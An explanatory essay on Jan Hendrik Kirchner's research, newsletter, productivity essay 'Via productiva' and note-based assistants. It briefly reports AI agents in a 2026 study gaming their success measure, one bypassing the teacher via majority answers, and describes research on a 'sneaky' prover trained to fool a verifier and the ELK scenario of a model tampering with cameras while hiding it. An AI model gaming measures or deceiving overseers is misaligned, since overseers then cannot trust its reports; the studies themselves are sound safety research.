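# Jan Hendrik Kirchner's essays on research productivity, tools and writing

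## Kirchner and his newsletter

Jan Hendrik Kirchner is an AI alignment researcher who trained as a computational neuroscientist. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and Kirchner has worked on it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Since 2021 he has also written a free Substack newsletter, *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*, which many readers know as Universal Prior, from its web address. Most of the essays are about minds, mathematics and machine learning. A few describe which problems he avoids, what software he has built to help himself think, and how he gets an essay written.

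### From neurons to language models

Kirchner did his doctoral research at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, where he worked with Julijana Gjorgjieva on the wiring of single neurons. A neuron receives its inputs through synapses, which are contact points along its branching fibres, the dendrites. Neighbouring synapses tend to carry related signals, and what a synapse responds to can also shift gradually with its distance from the cell body. *Emergence of local and global synaptic organization on cortical dendrites* (Kirchner and Gjorgjieva, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how this organization could arise early in life, when the developing brain generates patterned activity of its own. The model reproduced synaptic clustering in the visual cortex of both ferrets and mice. A later paper, *Dendritic growth and synaptic organization from activity-independent cues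 and local activity-dependent plasticity* (Kirchner, Euler and colleagues, 2025), also covers the growth of the dendrites. Kirchner had been working in AI for two years when it came out.

Kirchner turned to alignment in his newsletter before he did so in his job. In November 2022 he and Samuel Nellessen posted an introduction to "Hebbian natural abstractions", which drew on neuroscience to ask how the concepts in one mind might translate into another's, as a route to teaching machines human values. On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a tool for detecting machine-written text, with Kirchner named first of four authors. OpenAI reported in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that the tool recognised 26% of the AI-written passages in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

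The failed detector is still a useful illustration of two ideas that much of Kirchner's writing depends on. A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In training, the program predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its millions or billions of internal numbers to make the true token slightly more probable. This is repeated across an enormous collection of writing. To generate text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and predicts again. Researchers call a program trained this way a base model, and it is good at continuing documents but not very good at following instructions.

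Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of material. OpenAI's staff fine-tuned a language model on pairs of texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by a machine, until it could tell them apart. Fine-tuning on a decade of personal notes instead would produce a model that writes somewhat like their author. Kirchner did roughly this in 2021 with an assistant he named #IAN.

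People disagree about how deeply such further training changes a model. On the forum LessWrong, where he posts as Jan, Kirchner discussed an essay by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who treats today's chatbots as base models playing a lightly sketched character. Kirchner found this a useful way to think about base models but a poor description of models after further training. He allowed that a little extra training might only strengthen or weaken existing tendencies, but said that enough reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) creates new circuitry in the network.

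### Weak teachers and strong students

At OpenAI, Kirchner worked on the Superalignment team, which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led from mid-2023. Its task was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The standard alignment method trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, but nobody can read a million lines of complicated code and be sure it does what the user asked.

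Superhuman models did not exist to experiment on, so the team looked for a stand-in. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with Kirchner among the primary authors, put a small model in the place of the human. They first fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those flawed labels. Finally they fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

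PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the small model scores 60% on a test, the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%, and the large model trained on the small model's flawed labels scores 75%. The flawed labels have then recovered half the gap. If the large model had simply copied the small model, it would have recovered none of it. We can hope for more because the large model has already learned a good deal about the task from its general training, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do.

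On a collection of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of the older GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. When the researchers changed the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the label, the figure rose to nearly 80%. It was only about 10% for the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of several chatbot replies people will prefer. This result is discouraging because companies use such predictions to train their assistants. The better results may also be too optimistic, because GPT-4 had read a great deal of human writing relevant to these tasks, so its knowledge may have been easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be. Burns and his coauthors presented the methods as proofs of concept.

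*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds on what the student can achieve, which depend on the quality of the teacher and worsen if the student trains too long on the teacher's labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Kirchner and Leike, set nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude to work on the problem. On small models, these agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had spent a week tuning earlier methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method carried over well to mathematics (94%) and less well to code (47%). A trial on a full-size commercial model brought no statistically significant gain. Some agents also gamed the measure, including one that bypassed the teacher on mathematics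 problems by relying on the most common answer, which was usually right.

OpenAI had already disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. Leike moved to Anthropic the same month, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*.

### Answers that people can check

Another paper from the team's work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (July 2024), bears more directly on writing. Kirchner and Yining Chen shared first authorship and tossed a coin for the order. They and their colleagues asked whether a correct solution is also legible, meaning that a person can check it.

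They began by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked each question several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right number. The team then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors could reliably judge solutions written before the training, but they were slower and made more mistakes with the later ones.

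The remedy was a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. A large model, the prover, is randomly assigned a "helpful" or "sneaky" role. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that it rates as convincing. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest deceptive solutions. In the runs they report most fully, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round.

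Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find a deception that worked. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more correctly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's and were right far more often. They were right less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, and the paper calls this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

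Surprisingly, training a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check also made them clearer to people. The evidence comes only from school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer, and from judgements made under time pressure. The finding that sneaky solutions also became harder for humans to catch rests on a pilot study with design flaws noted in the paper. The method can't be applied directly to essays, which have no answer key. But the problem that prompted it also affects prose, since a model can raise its score while its text gets worse for the reader. Kirchner ran into this again in 2026 when he tried to have a model grade his own paragraphs.

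By then he had followed Leike to Anthropic. His LessWrong profile still describes him as a PhD student in Frankfurt, which has been out of date for years. In August 2026, the Foresight Institute's profile page, *Jan Kirchner*, listed him as a researcher at Anthropic focusing on alignment and model safety. It also credited him with work on the GPT-4 technical report and on watermarks for machine-written text.

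### The newsletter

Kirchner wrote most of the newsletter before any of this. In *Via productiva*, a 2022 essay about traps that waste researchers' time, he mentions publishing an essay every week while finishing his doctorate, and says he wonders how he manages it. The run ended on 23 January 2023, eight days before OpenAI announced the text detector. He probably stopped because of his new job. His next post came on 15 June 2025. He published one more that July, then none until April 2026, when he published four essays in a month.

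The newsletter directory Reletter listed 71 issues in its entry *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses* by June 2026. Only nine came after the long gap, so about sixty date from Kirchner's doctoral years and the few weeks that followed. He acknowledges the irregularity openly in *On Slop*, his June 2026 essay on machine-written prose, where he says that he forces himself to publish and adds in a footnote, "Except for the many long months where I don't."

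A universal prior, an idea from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, assigns a starting probability to every possible string of data. That probability is the sum of the weights of the computer programs that would print the string, and a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, because simpler explanations start with more probability before any evidence comes in.

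The newsletter covers a wide range of subjects. One essay from April 2026 argues that charging everybody the same price gives richer buyers the better deal, and that splitting the gains from each sale equally between buyer and seller would fix this. Another presents a toy model in which one estimates a number one decimal digit at a time. "Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart" starts from the puzzle of how Arnold Schwarzenegger reached the top in several unrelated careers. In May, Kirchner used a theorem about how beliefs should change with evidence to explain why a novel about an AI researcher had slightly disappointed him. The newsletter also includes fiction, such as "A permitted value of resting", which Kirchner thought of in the shower and had Claude write. He is open about this kind of help, and calls writing with AI "essentially the premise of this blog".

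Advice on work and writing is a small part of all this. Five essays carry most of it:

- *Making of #IAN* (2021), on the assistant he made by fine-tuning a language model on his notes
- *Via productiva* (2022), on what not to do
- "TSPSIs and How I Write" (28 December 2022), on his writing process
- *Making of IAN v2* (18 July 2025), on the assistant's successor
- *On Slop* (June 2026), on drafting with a language model and repairing the result

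## What "Via productiva" tells researchers to avoid

Kirchner wrote *Via productiva* in 2022, probably early in the year. He mentions AlphaCode, a competitive-coding program that DeepMind announced on 2 February, and he released an audio version of the essay on 24 July. He opens by telling readers who want to be productive to stop reading and get to work. He then describes three traps: research problems that grow as one works on them, effort that has no effect on the result, and the excess of information online. His evidence is his own experience, including an undergraduate programming contest and many album covers, and he offers no measurements.

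### The case against advice

Kirchner likes some of the side effects of advice. Giving it expresses trust, and asking for help is good for one's social life. But he has three reasons to doubt that advice passes on much useful information.

People rarely know why they succeeded, and their own explanation is probably wrong. Almost any advice also has an opposite that sounds just as sensible. Some people need to be told to be kinder to themselves and others to stop making excuses, but their social circle may give them the wrong advice. Kirchner's examples are drug users whose friends recommend more drugs, and rationalists whose friends recommend more rationality techniques. Finally, the people with the most relevant insight are busy using it, so most advice comes from people with spare time. He thinks mentors are valuable because busy people also like giving advice but are choosier about who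 gets it.

He is also put off by some of the self-improvement exercises popular on LessWrong, such as "Hamming circles", in which a small group talks through each member's most important problem. They are named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues over lunch what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. That April, Kirchner (2022) wondered in *Applied Mathematical Logic For The Practicing Researcher* whether Hamming's colleagues eventually banished him from the table.

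Kirchner responds to these objections with the *via negativa*, a term he takes from the essayist Nassim Taleb. We know more reliably what does harm than what does good, so it is safer to tell people what not to do. He says this partly answers his objections, and he leaves the reader to work out what remains.

The objection about causes is weaker against advice on what to avoid. A researcher may not know why one project succeeded, but after seeing five projects stall in the same way, she can be fairly confident about the pattern. The other objections still mostly apply. The opposite of "Don't get stuck on an endless problem" is "don't give up too early", and some readers will need the second warning more than the first. Busy people are no more likely to write warnings than tips. Kirchner also worries that his habits may suit only him, and may stop working even for him once his circumstances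 change, and a list of things to avoid has the same weakness.

### Problems that grow as you work on them

Kirchner thinks many research problems behave like the Hydra of Greek myth, which grew two new heads for every one that Heracles cut off. Someone looks up a fact and is still on Wikipedia hours later, or picks the wrong strategy for a proof and keeps doing algebra without getting anywhere. Researchers also like to demolish a problem when solving it would be enough, by working out every variation and writing a long treatise on how they did it.

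He suggests tracking the branching factor, the number of new subproblems each step introduces. If it stays above 1, the approach is probably wrong, or at least infeasible.

Kirchner gives no numbers, but a standard calculation, which is not in his essay, shows how much depends on that threshold. Start with one problem, and suppose that settling any problem opens *b* new ones on average. The first problem leads to *b* more, those lead to *b*² more, and so on. If *b* is below 1, the expected total is

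1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 / (1 − b)

The researcher can expect to deal with 5 problems in all if the branching factor is 0.8, and 20 if it is 0.95. At 1 or above, the expected total is infinite. If each problem takes a week, a researcher who mistakes a factor of 0.95 for 0.8 will plan for five weeks of work and face about twenty.

Nobody knows the branching factor in advance, and it is hard to measure even halfway through. Suppose the number of new problems varies randomly from step to step. After 20 steps, a project with a factor of 0.9 will have opened about 18 new problems and one with a factor of 1.1 about 22, but luck can easily shift either count by four or five. A researcher who has counted 20 new problems can't tell whether her project is sure to end or may never end.

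Counting problems this way also leaves out their size. A common way to sort a long list is to split it in half, sort each half by the same method, and merge the results. Each split turns one problem into two, so the branching factor is 2 at almost every step, yet the method is fast because the pieces keep shrinking until they are trivial to sort. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the new problems are smaller, as well as how many there are. Kirchner's test works best as a reason to pause and reassess, and his cautious wording allows for that.

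### The model that never quite fits

Kirchner expects to meet a Hydra most reliably in data analysis. His example is fitting a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a system that switches between states nobody can observe directly. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state produces its own typical pattern of data. A neuroscientist might suppose that an animal alternates between alert and drowsy, and that a certain neuron fires quickly in one state and slowly in the other. An algorithm then estimates the firing rates and the chances of switching that make a recording of the neuron most probable.

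The analyst usually chooses the number of states beforehand, and the algorithm finds that many whether or not the animal has them. If the data have no clear hidden structure, the results look unconvincing, and the analyst is tempted to keep adjusting the analysis. Kirchner lists the usual steps: clean the data, change the number of states, transform the observations, change the settings of the fitting algorithm, and repeat.

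He objects that this is futile, because improving one aspect of the analysis makes the others worse, and that it biases the result. We can illustrate the bias with our own numbers. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, then 20 independent attempts on pure noise will produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Successive refits of the same data aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the analyst is still likely to stop at whichever version looks good.

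Kirchner suggests dropping the model for a while and returning to the raw data and simple statistics. He also recommends writing down one's implicit assumptions and changing them, and trying to get a "no" instead of a "yes". With a hidden Markov model, for example, one could shuffle the recording in time and fit the model again. If it describes the shuffled version just as well, it has captured nothing about how the animal moves from one state to another.

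If none of this helps, he would shelve the project. That is much easier with several others under way, so he recommends running projects in parallel. This is sensible advice for someone who controls their own time, but a doctoral student with one dataset and one supervisor may not have much choice.

### When to keep going anyway

Kirchner admits he doesn't know how to avoid Hydra problems in general. Sometimes a researcher has to work through pages of worsening algebra before the branching factor suddenly drops sharply. Sometimes the new problems are deep, important and separable enough to work on one at a time. Years of working on a Hydra problem might also teach useful skills, provided the researcher eventually moves on to something else. He advises staying away unless the problem is important enough to justify a lifetime without progress.

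This is a serious gap, since a problem that is about to collapse and one that never will can look the same to the person working on it. Kirchner goes a little further in a LessWrong comment, posted as Jan. He had written about how well people play chess when drunk, and was explaining why he hadn't gone deeper into the neuroscience. Everybody already has an opinion on whether lockdowns work, he said, so adding anything useful takes a huge amount of careful work, but the question is important enough to be worth it. Hardly anyone has studied drunk chess, so a little effort goes a long way, but the subject is so unimportant that studying it in great depth would add little. "Knowing which rabbit holes not to go down is an important skill," he wrote. This rule is easier to apply than the branching factor, because one can judge before starting how much an answer is worth and how many people have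 already looked for it.

In a footnote to *Via productiva*, Kirchner also predicted that Eliciting Latent Knowledge, or ELK, would turn out to be a Hydra problem, because each partial answer seemed to make it far more complex. The Alignment Research Center had posed ELK as a step towards safe AI. *Trustbreaker*, an online response to the center's proposal, summarises the setup. Developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may contain the information that the footage is false, and the problem is how to train it to report this.

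This prediction is hard to score in 2026 because Kirchner set no deadline and gave no way of counting the subproblems. Even a complete solution wouldn't clearly prove him wrong, since he allows that a Hydra can collapse after long effort.

His later work offers some indirect evidence. The weak-to-strong experiments dealt with a related problem, how to get a strong model to use what it knows when its teacher knows less. In 2026, automated researchers nearly solved this problem on small models, but they did worse elsewhere and gamed the measure, which left new problems to solve. Kirchner had predicted roughly this pattern, but the support is weak at best because weak-to-strong training is a narrower problem than ELK.

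### Effort that changes nothing

In the early 2000s, Kirchner spent what he calls "an insane amount of time" adding cover art by hand to his music collection in Windows Media Player. He told himself that once the library was complete, each new album would take only a little work. Then Spotify made it all useless. He calls this kind of thing optimization in null space.

The term comes from linear algebra, where the null space of a function is the set of inputs that it maps to zero. Suppose the quality of a paper depends on the hours *x* that its author spends checking the analysis and the hours *y* that she spends choosing fonts, according to the formula

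quality = 3x + 0y

The null space contains every pair of the form (0, y). If she has already spent ten hours on fonts and spends another forty, she moves by (0, 40), and the quality of the paper doesn't change.

Effort can be wasted even when both activities are useful. If quality were *x* + *y*, the null space would be the line *y* = −*x*, and a researcher could spend all week moving hours from one task to the other without improving the paper. Real outcomes are seldom this simple, so Kirchner also suggests picturing a sombrero-shaped surface with a circular trough around the middle. If lower is better, somebody at the bottom of the trough can walk around it forever without doing any better.

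Kirchner says the idea is essentially the 80-20 rule, which is to focus on the 20% of effort that produces 80% of the outcome. He likes the rule, but it doesn't help anyone find that 20%, and he gives three situations in which it doesn't apply straightforwardly.

The rule of aiming for a fixed standard and stopping there fails under competition. If an applicant for a dream job follows it, the other applicants will try to beat that standard. Kirchner compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the highest bidder wins. If all applicants agreed to put in 20% effort, they would waste less energy and the employer would get a more realistic idea of how they work, but each applicant would have a reason to break the agreement. The rule also fails where results stay proportional to effort for a long time. For a sufficiently important task, it can be simpler to go all out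 than to work out how much effort would be enough.

Researchers can't identify the vital 20% from the concept of a null space either, so Kirchner adds three rules of thumb. He recommends cutting overhead aggressively, for example by picking any note-taking system and using it instead of searching for the perfect one. He also recommends looking for things that scale, such as meeting new people and starting new projects. New projects scale because the expected number of successes keeps rising even if each project is somewhat less likely to succeed. For example, if one project has an 80% chance of success and splitting the same time among three lowers the chance to 50% each, the expected number of successes rises from 0.8 to 1.5. Artificial intelligence scales too, which is part of why digital assistants interest him.

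The remaining rule is for when results have become noisy but aren't yet good enough. Kirchner would then make small, robust improvements rather than try to revolutionize anything. His example is a university contest in which each team wrote a program to play games whose rules the program would receive only at the start of play. Some teams packed their programs with tricks for guessing which game they were playing. Kirchner's team read the programming language's documentation and wrote a very fast version of alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks ahead through possible moves and skips those that can't affect the choice. They won by a wide margin.

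The explanation is plausible, since a faster search helps in every game, while a guessing trick helps only when the guess is right. But it is the winner's own account of why he won, and Kirchner began the essay by warning that such accounts are probably wrong. The anecdote also shows how hard it can be to recognise the null space, since polishing a standard algorithm might have looked before the contest like effort that changes nothing.

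By this point the essay has mostly abandoned the *via negativa*. "Look for things that scale" is ordinary positive advice, and Kirchner admits in a footnote that the essay turned into advice ("Shame on me"). The objections he raised at the start therefore apply fully to these rules.

Kirchner's most useful warning is that a project may be in null space if it doesn't start to bring benefits soon after it begins. He anticipates the objection that university and musical instruments take years to bring benefits, and replies that people who don't enjoy university should probably leave, and people who don't enjoy learning an instrument are probably doing it wrong. Enjoyment then counts as an early benefit. That keeps piano lessons out of null space, but it does the same for the album covers, which Kirchner recalls adding because the mosaic looked pretty. Whether effort is in null space depends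 on what one wants from it, so the warning is only useful to someone who has already decided what counts as a result.

### Paying less attention

In the last part of *Via productiva*, Kirchner argues that far too much happens online for anyone to follow, so people need good filters. He suggests having fewer opinions, staying out of the debate of the day, and ignoring most things that don't make sense at the moment. He starts from the science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon's remark that ninety percent of everything is crap, but prefers a milder version: "ninety percent of everything is not immediately useful to you."

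Kirchner says a good filter lets only the first-order approximation of an idea into long-term memory. In mathematics, this is the simple part of a formula that gets the answer roughly right before any corrections. For a hidden Markov model, it might be "unseen states that switch, each producing different data". This is enough to recognise the idea later, and anyone writing an essay that needs the details will have to return to the source anyway. He would also discard most anecdotes and remember people's motivations rather than details.

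Kirchner described something similar on LessWrong when he explained how he reads scientific papers. He files a paper's claim as something the author believes, and does a lot more work before believing it himself. He thinks knowing what the author believes is still valuable, because authors base their beliefs on conversations with colleagues and failed attempts as well as on the published experiments. This habit would suit most readers, since it lets them remember a claim without deciding at once whether it is true.

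It is less clear that researchers can safely ignore the rest. Kirchner says that somebody else will hopefully take the discarded ideas seriously, and that anything important would probably come up repeatedly. But if everyone followed this advice, nobody would be left to take those ideas seriously, and ideas often come up again because they are fashionable. He calls this part of the essay "Don't listen to Cassandra", after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed, and adds that anyone who meets a real Cassandra should listen to her. But someone who waited for other people to repeat her warning about the wooden horse would have ignored her, even though she was right.

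## Assistants built from his own notes

Kirchner spent a two-week holiday in 2021 turning his own notes into a language model called #IAN, short for *intelligence artificielle neuronale*. In July 2025 he built a successor, IAN v2, which uses the notes very differently.

### Training a model on ten years of messages

Kirchner got the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has written about "digital people", copies of a person that run on a computer. In *Making of #IAN*, Kirchner says that most productivity tools only reduce the effort a task takes, while a digital copy could also raise the limit on what one person gets done. He wanted a crude version of such a copy. A chatbot that imitated the physicist Richard Feynman already existed, but Kirchner would have had to translate Feynman's explanations into his own terms, and he reasoned that he was the person best suited to extend his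 own thoughts.

Kirchner gathered about 50 megabytes of text from email, WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook and the note-taking app Roam Research. At six bytes a word, that is around eight million words. He then fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, on chips that Google lends to researchers through its TPU Research Cloud. Notes in Roam link to one another, but he had to flatten them into plain text for training, which lost all the links.

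Kirchner could prompt #IAN from the command line, call it from inside Roam to continue a note, or use it through a keyboard he had written for his Android phone. Roam was the main reason for the project. He sometimes wanted an old note but couldn't remember its keywords or location, and he hoped a model could help. #IAN produced a loose string of thoughts on political polarisation that mentioned "mood affiliation", an idea from the economist Tyler Cowen. Kirchner couldn't remember making that connection. This may help someone think, but it isn't the same as finding a note, because he couldn't tell whether the link came from his own writing or from GPT-J's general training.

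Like other base models, #IAN was bad at answering questions. When Kirchner asked for the capital of Spain, it generated more questions, including one about the length of the human foot. When he typed the beginning of the answer instead, it completed it with Seville the first time and Madrid the second. Lists worked best because each prompt then gave him several ideas to choose from.

Kirchner quotes a formula from the AI researcher Leo Gao for how much this kind of choosing flatters a model. If someone needs *N* attempts to get one good text of *L* tokens, then the model falls short by about

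log₂(N) / L bits per token

The model would have to make good texts *N* times as probable, an improvement of log₂(*N*) bits spread over *L* tokens. If one paragraph in sixteen is good and each has 200 tokens, the shortfall is 4/200, or 0.02 bits per token. Even with this small shortfall, the user has to read sixteen paragraphs to find the good one.

Kirchner also suggests, half-jokingly, changing what counts as good output. He was happy to let #IAN choose a tattoo or something to draw, because those choices have no wrong answer. He didn't feel ready to follow its investment plan, which was mostly to spend more on research, travel and learning. Changing the standard to fit the output, however, makes it impossible to find out whether the tool helps.

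### Why #IAN ended

In *Making of IAN v2*, Kirchner says that #IAN took 20 seconds to generate a paragraph of perhaps 200 tokens, so the sixteen attempts above would take more than five minutes. He admits that the results "frankly don't make too much sense", but still calls #IAN "one hell of a party trick". He says he got a lot of good use out of it in Roam, and that it helped with every post in the newsletter.

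#IAN needed a bank of Google's chips running all the time, which became too expensive when his grant ran out. Meanwhile his collection of notes had grown slow and hard to search. He had hoped that #IAN would give him direct access to everything valuable in it, but #IAN was even more chaotic than he was and made the problem worse. His work also shifted towards programming, and he stopped taking notes. He tried to revive #IAN with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt, but that didn't work either. Commercial fine-tuning services tempted him, but he didn't know which company he could trust with his data.

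To explain the trouble with his notes, Kirchner cites Every's *The Fall of Roam* (2022), which he summarises as saying that notes are easy to create and hard to structure. The essay's writer, a former daily user of Roam, also reports spending far more time creating links than following them, and rarely wanting to look through old notes while thinking or writing. This is more damaging to the case for an assistant that finds old notes, because it is of little use to someone who seldom wants them.

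### Tools for other researchers

In early 2022 Kirchner joined a team at the AI Safety Camp, a programme where small groups work on research projects, to build tools for alignment researchers. The team used *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (2022), which is among the posts on Kirchner's forum profile, to ask researchers what they needed. The team was considering tools that would summarise existing research, expand outlines into full posts, or suggest counterexamples. It planned to keep its methods private because tools that speed up safety research could also speed up the development of more powerful AI.

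Another member of the team published the answers that December in *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (jacquesthibs, 2022). Only 22 people had replied, so they may not represent the field. Eleven used Google Docs, six pen and paper, and five Roam. Many complained that there was too much to read and that writing was slow. One respondent had produced far too many ideas to find the relevant ones when facing a problem, much as Kirchner had in Roam.

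The survey asked researchers to assume that each proposed tool would work, so it measured what they wished for. Many strongly agreed that they would be more productive if simulated versions of their favourite researchers commented on their drafts. Respondents most often named conversation with other people as the source of their insights. This is a problem for the idea behind #IAN, because it gave Kirchner more of his own thoughts and these researchers mostly wanted other people's.

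The team also studied the alignment literature itself. For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected articles from online forums and academic preprints. According to the forum version, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a program converted each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar articles lay close together. They then sorted the articles with k-means, which assigns each article to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its articles, and repeats both steps until the groups barely change.

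This produced five groups, which the team skimmed and named:

- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment
- alignment foundations, on basic concepts and theory
- tool alignment, on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output
- AI governance
- value alignment, on learning what people want

The foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work, but comparatively few researchers produced it, and it had little connection to the applied groups. K-means always finds as many groups as the analyst requests, and the team chose five using a standard rule of thumb, so the field may not really divide into those five groups.

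The number of alignment preprints in the team's data seemed to fall after 2020, although the field was growing. The team suspected that it had missed recent papers, since many of the reading lists it had used dated from 2020 or earlier. It trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers they cite, ran it on a large collection of AI preprints, and added those that scored above 75%. With these papers included, the number of preprints rose rapidly after 2020. They also filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment, so part of that gap probably came from the team's original selection of papers.

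The team hoped others would use the dataset for search engines and writing assistants. The announcements of two AI safety chatbots in 2023 link to the work.

### From tags to a knowledge graph

Kirchner returned to his own notes in July 2025, during his first week off in what felt like forever. In 2021 he had wanted to be more productive, but this time he mainly wanted to preserve things, because so much was happening and his memory was "miserable".

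Kirchner began by sorting the tags in his Roam notes by number of mentions. For each common tag, he had Claude Sonnet 4 search the notes, look up background on the web, and write a report with a summary, technical details and links to related reports. He told it to separate observation from inference and to link each observation to its source, which he says mostly stopped it from making things up. He then moved everything into Obsidian, an app that stores notes as plain-text markdown files. The result is a knowledge graph, with pages as points and links as lines between them.

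One report covers local and global organization in the brain, which Kirchner studied for his doctorate. Another covers coffee, which has over 300 mentions, and describes it as "a ritualistic anchor for starting the day". He admits the coffee tag is among his least informative. Sorting by frequency favours such everyday subjects, since a diarist may mention them far more often than a good idea.

Rerunning the whole process would cost too much, so Kirchner devised a cheaper way to update the pages. When he notices a mistake or a new connection, he writes it in his daily journal. A program finds what has changed in the journal and which concepts the new entries link to, and the model proposes edits to those pages. Kirchner reviews each edit and accepts more than 95% of them.

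This figure measures how often he agrees with the model, which isn't quite the same as how often the model is right. He built the system because he forgets things, and he is least likely to catch an error about something he has forgotten. A reviewer who accepts 19 out of 20 edits also has little reason to read the next one carefully.

Kirchner started without knowing what the pages would be for, and the last step of his plan read only "... profit". He found a use for them with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which can search, read and edit files. He runs it in his notes folder with instructions to act as IAN v2, and a plugin adds his latest journal page. In the LessWrong version of *Making of IAN v2*, he asks it to look at his draft of that post. It finds the file in 39 seconds and replies that he is about a third of the way through an outline from 12 July. Kirchner says the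 new system is better "in every way that matters" than #IAN, which had no way to look up a file.

### Model weights or readable files

#IAN stored what it learned from Kirchner's notes in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. IAN v2 leaves the notes in files that he can read himself, which makes errors much easier to check. When #IAN described a friend doing something plausible, it gave him no source to look up. IAN v2 can point him to the original entry, and although the summary may still be wrong, he can quickly find out.

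The programmer Willison, in *14 items tagged “fine-tuning”*, quotes guidance that fine-tuning works better for teaching a style or a specialised task than for teaching facts. If the facts are in the prompt, the model can consult them, like notes in an open-book exam. #IAN fits this guidance well, since it sounded like Kirchner but by his account in 2021 had never recounted an event that actually happened. Written instructions may instead be poor at conveying style. Posting as Jan, Kirchner later said that he had Claude Code write a guide to his style for the model to follow, and that the result was "very underwhelming" and full of embarrassing jokes. These are only two informal trials, but they suggest using files for facts and training for style.

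Files are also easier to update. #IAN could learn from new notes only through more training, and Kirchner considered saving its best outputs for a month and then fine-tuning again. He can correct a file in seconds and give the same folder to a better model next year. *Building a Second Brain with Claude Code and Obsidian* (Park, 2026) describes a similar method from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a model maintains a wiki so that it needn't piece together the same knowledge for every question. This may be why IAN v2 worked when Kirchner's earlier attempt at retrieval failed, but language models had also improved greatly in the meantime.

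The costs are harder to compare because Kirchner gives no totals. #IAN's chips had to keep running even when he wasn't using them. IAN v2 costs money only when he uses it, but it has to read the files each time, and finding that one draft took 26,000 tokens. The original reports were expensive enough that he joked about hiding the API bill from his wife.

The notes also contain information about other people. Kirchner thought it was acceptable to train #IAN on this as long as he used the model like a private notebook, and he never released the weights in case someone could extract real events from them. If a friend regrets telling him something, Kirchner can delete it from a file, whereas reliably removing it from a model would probably require retraining. But IAN v2 sends the notes it reads to Anthropic. Kirchner is mostly comfortable with this because he knows how the company works, and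 he expects most people to be more wary.

Some proposals still rely on updating a model's weights. In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern proposes assistants that imitate their user's values and preferences, partly through "dynamic evaluation", in which a model keeps training on text as it reads. Such an assistant could keep learning between rounds of fine-tuning, but its user would again have trouble checking what it had learned.

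### When the AI is you

By 2025 Kirchner saw his assistant, IAN v2, as an exercise in alignment. AI companies train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest, and have to rely on vague ideas of what people in general want. IAN v2 has "a much more concrete alignment target: me". He can tell it his preferences, adapt its instructions to his situation, and correct it immediately. He acknowledges that this isn't what alignment originally meant, and that it has little to do with preventing AI from killing everyone.

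One person is a clearer target than humanity, but Kirchner makes the target less clear in a footnote by saying he means his preferences extended to subjects on which he has never stated an opinion. An assistant couldn't work those preferences out from his journals, and he might not know them himself. His preferences also change. An assistant that had faithfully learned his aims in 2021 would still have been trying to make him more productive in 2025, when he mostly wanted to remember things.

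Kirchner says that accepting and rejecting edits teaches the system what he wants. Accepted edits change the pages it reads later, but a rejected edit leaves the page as it was. He describes no step that records the rejection, so the model could suggest the same edit again. When he reviews edits, he is also checking the descriptions of him in the pages, which is easier than checking whether an assistant would act as he would.

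### Whether the assistants paid off

In *Via productiva*, Kirchner warns that a system may be wasted effort if it doesn't start to help soon. He never explicitly applies this test to #IAN. He found #IAN surprisingly useful for writing from the start, but it failed to make his notes more accessible, which was the main reason he built it.

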